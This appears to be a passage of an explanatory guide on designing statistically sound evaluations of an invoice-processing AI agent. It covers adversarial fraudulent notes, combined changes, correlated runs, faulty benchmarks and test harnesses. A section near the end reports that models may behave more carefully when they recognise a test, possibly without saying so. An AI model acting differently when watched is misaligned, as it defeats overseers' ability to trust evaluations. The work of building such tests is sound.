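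The second harness gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared in every later prompt. No model earned more partial credit on long tasks with the notepad, and Kimi K2.5 earned 0.14 less. Writing notes used up steps and the notes took up space in the prompt, so this result is evidence against simple notepads but not against every kind of memory.

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on the longest tasks to the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. But a long task succeeds only if all its parts do. Four independent parts at 92.9% each would all succeed only 74% of the time, which is below the 79.8% for undivided tasks. Dividing the work helps if someone can check each part before the next one begins. If the checks caught every failure and the agent could retry each failed part once, with an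 independent chance of success, all four parts would succeed about 98% of the time.

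## Designing an evaluation that detects brittleness

"The agent handles invoices reliably" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. The firm could instead test whether the agent succeeds on at least 80% of batches of 50 to 400 invoices under every condition the firm expects, and complies with fewer than 1% of fraudulent payment requests. A batch succeeds if at least 99% of its entries are right, every exception reaches a person, and the agent schedules no payment to the wrong account. The 80% pass mark is acceptable because a clerk reviews every batch before any money moves, but it would be too low for unsupervised work.

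Wrong payments need their own limit because an agent can make a wrong payment even when it does most of a job well. In *ShellBench*, Koc and colleagues found that agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts (40.3%) at a freight reconciliation task. Across all their tasks, 9.9% of the attempts that met every criterion for correct work still failed a safety criterion.

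The claim also has to name the model version, harness, tools, spending limit, temperature and people who answer the agent's questions. If any of these changes, the old result is for a different system. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Testers sometimes set it to zero to get steadier results, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this can increase the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero triples that variance, because the model always gives its likelier answer and every chance becomes 0 or 1.

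### Two lengths and four conditions

Suppose the firm has 200 archived batches of 400 invoices, with entries that its auditors have checked. The first 50 invoices of each batch serve as a short version. At both lengths, the agent works under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The archived invoices and full instructions |
| Shifted inputs | The same purchases in Brazilian layouts and number formats, some from suppliers that are not in its records |
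| Adversarial prompts | The archived invoices with fraudulent notes, which testers have revised against this agent |
| No stated criterion | The archived invoices and a request to "sort out the supplier accounts" |

For the last condition, the finance director writes down what she wants before the test. The graders use this as their rubric, but the agent can learn it only by asking her.

Testing each condition at both short and long lengths helps to locate a fault. If the agent handles Brazilian invoices in batches of 50 but not 400, it can read them, and its errors probably accumulate. If it fails at both lengths, it may be misreading the invoices. A test that used long batches only for familiar invoices would miss the first problem.

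### Changes that do harm only in combination

An agent can also handle each change separately but fail when two occur together. Suppose it detects fraud by comparing the bank details on an invoice with those on the supplier's earlier invoices. It passes the adversarial condition because it has records for those suppliers, and it passes the shifted condition because all the invoices are genuine. But when a fraudster imitates a new Brazilian supplier, the agent has no earlier bank details to compare, and it schedules the payment.

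If two changes acted separately, each would remove its usual share of successes. For example, if success is 97% on unchanged batches, 95% with shifted inputs and 94% with adversarial prompts, the predicted rate for both changes together is:

0.97 × (0.95/0.97) × (0.94/0.97) ≈ 92%

A rate far below 92% would mean that the changes interact, so the firm adds four more conditions at 400 invoices, one for each pair of changes and one for all three. It tests the pairs too because one change can hide the harm of another when all three are combined. For example, an agent with no stated criterion might send every doubtful invoice to a person, which would also stop the fraudulent ones. The design has 12 combinations of length and condition, and running each batch once in every combination takes 2,400 runs.

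### How much 200 runs can show

The number of runs determines how small a fall the test can distinguish from luck. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90% on unchanged batches and 80% on shifted ones. If all runs are independent, each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power). The terms in square brackets are the variances of a single run in each condition. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 runs per condition.

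*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends running the whole benchmark about nine times per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 times to detect a one-point improvement, assuming typical variation between runs. These figures account for chance differences between runs of the same tasks, but not for how the score might change with a different set of tasks.

Repeated runs of one task are rarely independent, as METR's data showed, so extra attempts at the same batch add little information. The within-task correlation ρ, also called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. With n tasks and k runs of each, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is:

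n × k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the firm used only 40 batches, ran each five times and found a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same batch, its 200 runs would be equivalent to about 59 independent runs (200/3.4). That is enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, but not one from 90% to 80%. Even unlimited repeats of the 40 batches would be equivalent to only about 67 independent runs, so the firm gains more from adding batches than from repeating them.

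A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models 64 times on questions from GAIA and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time and had a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 with search was right 44.2% of the time and had a correlation of 0.63. Newer agents may differ, so the firm should estimate the correlation from a small trial.

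Ignoring the correlation makes results look too precise. At a success rate of 90%, treating the 200 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is 46% smaller than the correct figure of 3.9. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Even Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a formula for error bars that divides by the total number of runs, although their later formula separates differences between tasks from differences between runs.

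Different batches can also be correlated, for example if they contain invoices from the same supplier. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage tripled once he accounted for the shared passages. The firm should likewise treat batches that share unusual suppliers as a group.

### When the agent makes no mistakes

The limit on fraud needs a separate calculation, because the firm hopes to see no failures at all. If the agent falls for a fraction f of attacks, the chance that it resists n independent attacks is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about:

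f = 3/n

If a model withstands 300 independent attacks without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The attacks have to differ from one another. If the testers try 60 attacks five times each, and all five attempts at an attack always end the same way, they have 60 independent results, not 300, and can put the limit no lower than 5%.

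### Using the same batches in every condition

If one condition happened to get easier batches than another, the difference in scores would partly reflect the batches. Using the same batches in both conditions removes much of this difference. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for one agent under two conditions, A and B:

variance of the difference = [Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B) + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K] / n

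Here x is a batch's underlying success rate in a condition, σ² is the average variance between runs of the same batch, K is the number of runs per batch in each condition, and n is the number of batches. The covariance term is positive when batches that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other, which makes the difference less noisy. Without pairing, the term is zero.

The table gives the approximate numbers needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, assuming a within-task correlation of 0.6 in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between the batches' underlying success rates in the two conditions.

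| Design | Batches per condition | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different batches, one run each | 196 | 196 |
| Different batches, five runs each | 133 | 665 |
| Same batches, one run each | 106 | 106 |
| Same batches, five runs each | 43 | 215 |

Pairing nearly halves the number of batches needed when the agent runs each batch once, and cuts it by two thirds when the agent runs each batch five times. The reduction is smaller if the change alters which batches are difficult. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the paired designs need 140 batches with one run each, or 77 with five runs each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can simulate the effect of shared difficulty before a test begins.

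With 200 paired batches, the firm can also see which outcomes changed. Suppose 30 batches succeed only in their original form and 10 succeed only with shifted inputs, a net fall of 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, uses only these 40 batches. Its statistic is (|30 − 10| − 1)²/40, or 9.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Staff can then examine the 30 batches that failed only with shifted inputs for a common cause. The agent must start each run without memory of earlier ones, or it could learn the answers from another version of the same batch.

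### Two agents with the same average

A small test may miss a large fall in success, so finding no significant fall does not show that an agent is robust. The firm should instead require evidence that the success rate is above 80% in each condition. With 200 independent batches, an observed rate of 85% is just enough to conclude this with 95% confidence.

The results below are invented. Each percentage is the share of the same 200 batches that the agent completed successfully.

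| Invented results | Agent A, 50 invoices | Agent A, 400 invoices | Agent B, 50 invoices | Agent B, 400 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91% | 88% | 99% | 97% |
| Shifted inputs | 90% | 87% | 98% | 95% |
| Adversarial prompts | 90% | 87% | 98% | 94% |
| No stated criterion | 89% | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Shifted and adversarial | – | 86% | – | 48% |
| Shifted, no criterion | – | 86% | – | 90% |
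| Adversarial, no criterion | – | 86% | – | 88% |
| All three changes | – | 85% | – | 55% |
| Average of the 12 results | 87.6% | | 87.6% | |

B scores higher than A on unchanged batches of both lengths, and neither agent loses more than three points when the batch grows from 50 to 400 invoices. Shifted inputs lower each agent's score by one or two points. Adversarial prompts lower scores slightly more, but both agents stay above 85%. Without a stated criterion, B loses five points on long batches but still beats A by six. If the firm had stopped after these four rows, it would have chosen B, which averaged 96% against A's 88%.

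The next row, which combines shifted inputs with adversarial prompts, reverses that choice. A completes 86% of batches and B completes 48%, although B's results on each change alone suggested it would complete 92%. B passes with either of the other pairs of changes, so its failures come from fraud involving unfamiliar suppliers. B's completion rate is seven points higher with all three changes than with this pair, perhaps because it refers more invoices to people when its instructions are vague, but the difference could also be luck.

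A passes in every row, though only narrowly in the last. If it also resists all 300 attacks in the separate fraud test, it is fit for the use the firm described. B is not fit for that use, but it would be the better choice if the firm narrowed its claim and sent all invoices from new suppliers to a clerk. B would then never face the combination it fails on.

Ten of the results in each agent's columns involve at least one change. If the firm compared each of them with unchanged batches, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if no change had any effect. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the strongest of the ten results to be significant at the 0.5% level, the next at 0.56%, and so on. The firm should use this kind of correction when it says which changes harm an agent. It doesn't need one to approve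 an agent that has passed every condition, because an unfit agent could be approved only if it passed the condition in which it is unfit.

### Faulty tests

All these calculations assume that the grading is correct. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of AI programming, shows how hard that is to ensure. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports, and hidden software tests check whether a model has fixed the bug. Three experts had checked every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they found.

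Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The audit covered tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best models were failing only about 19% of tasks at the time, so faulty tests may account for many of their failures.

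OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and, between them, identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so they may contain undetected faults.

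Some of the broken tasks had tests that passed incomplete work, which may help explain how models scored 80.3% on the benchmark. If the tests for the broken 30% had always rejected correct work, no model could have scored above about 70%. Contamination may also have contributed, since a model that has memorized the original solution can supply details that the task leaves out.

Faulty tests can hide brittleness. If 30% of the firm's batches fail whatever the agent does, a fall in its success rate from 90% to 80% on the sound batches appears as a fall from 63% to 56% overall. A test that never checks bank details would hide successful fraud completely. Faulty tests also distort other measures. When Rabanser and colleagues removed faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, agents appeared better calibrated, because the old answer key had made some correct, confident agents look overconfident.

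The firm can check its tests by grading work of known quality. An accountant's correct ledger should pass, even if it reaches the right result by an unusual route. A ledger that approves everything or contains a single fraudulent payment should fail. People should also read a sample of the agents' work that passed, since they can't find tests that are too lenient by reading only the failures.

If a model does the grading, the firm can estimate its errors from batches that people have also graded. *Noisy but Valid* uses two error rates for this. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) calls the share of real failures that the judge catches its true positive rate, and the share of good work that it wrongly fails its false positive rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good batches. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, the judge will report:

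0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%

The firm should measure both rates in each condition. If the judge also misreads Brazilian number formats, its errors could look like the agent's brittleness.

The evaluation as a whole also needs to be tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adopts a method from Kaplan, which compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the test finds no difference where none exists. Kaplan also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the test should detect. The firm could run the unchanged condition twice, then test an agent whose software has been altered to misread one amount in every tenth batch.

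### Models that recognise a test

An agent may work more carefully when its situation looks like a test, and Anthropic's newest models sometimes write that they suspect one. Invented supplier names, perfectly tidy records or an unusual number of fraud attempts could reveal that the firm is running a test.

The best check is to put some test batches into the agent's ordinary queue, with payments blocked downstream, and compare the results with those from the formal test. If the agent succeeds on 98% of openly tested batches and 90% of hidden ones, about 134 independent batches in each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The firm could also run identical batches with and without a heading that says "evaluation". If the heading changes the results, the agent's performance depends partly on cues that it is being tested. Staff can search its written reasoning for remarks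 about tests, but finding none proves little, since a model may respond to such cues without mentioning them.

### A harness that distorts the result

A test harness can make a model look worse than it is, for example by stopping it too early. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong. This is fair if users will face the same limit, but otherwise it can penalize a model that would have reached the right answer with more time. A harness can also make a model look better than it is by giving it clean text when the firm's real system will supply blurred scans.

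The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Koc and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 percentage points in a harness called Pi, but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

The firm should run the final test in the harness it will use, with the same tools and limits. It can then rerun a sample of failed batches with more time and a larger budget. If many succeed, the limits caused the failures. A clerk can also attempt some failed batches using only the information and tools the agent had. If the clerk can't finish them either, the harness probably caused the failures.

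It helps to record unfinished batches separately from batches with wrong entries, because an agent that runs out of time needs a different remedy from one that finishes on time but pays the wrong supplier. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly records whether each run clears a minimum hurdle, then measures how consistent the scores are among the runs that do.

### Changes that alter the task or are already familiar

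A change meant to leave the task unchanged may alter the right answer. Converting an invoice might drop a minus sign and turn a credit note into a bill, or rewording an instruction might remove the exception for disputed invoices. If this happens in 10 of the 200 batches, even a perfectly robust agent will appear to lose five percentage points.

To check that supposedly harmless changes haven't altered the correct answers, accountants who haven't seen the answer key can work through the original and changed versions of a random sample of batches and compare their answers. If they find no mismatch in 60 batches, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of batches with altered answers. If only the number formats were changed, software can convert every invoice back and compare it with the original. The testers should also replace some fraudulent notes with harmless ones of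 the same length, to see whether the agent fails because of the fraud or just because text was added.

A test can also miss brittleness if the developer has already trained the model on the change being tested, since practice on Brazilian invoices may not help with the next unfamiliar layout. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new conditions, for example by renaming fields or reordering a database's responses, instead of relying on a fixed set. The firm can write some changes privately after the model's release and compare the agent's results on them with its results on well-known changes of similar difficulty. If success falls by 1 point on published layouts and 12 points on private ones, the 1-point drop is a poor guide to how the agent will handle the next new supplier. OpenAI also advises password-protecting benchmarks posted online, so that they are less likely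 to end up in training data.

### Longer batches and stronger opponents

Even a perfect evaluation on batches of up to 400 invoices would not test a batch of 1,600. Suppose an agent succeeds on 97% of batches of 100 and 90% of batches of 400. If its risk of failure per invoice stays constant, it will succeed on about 66% of batches of 1,600. But if its working memory fills up after 500 invoices and it starts to lose earlier entries, it might fail on every batch of that size. Both possibilities fit the results up to 400 equally well, so the firm can't tell which is right by running more tests at those lengths. It can limit batches to 400 or build longer tests.

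The fraud test also can't guarantee safety against an attacker who works harder than the testers. If an attack method succeeds 0.5% of the time, testers who try it 300 times have a 22% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A more skilled attacker might also find a method the testers never thought of, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply to attacks unlike those in the sample. The firm should therefore keep final approval of new bank details outside the agent's control, however well the agent does in the test.
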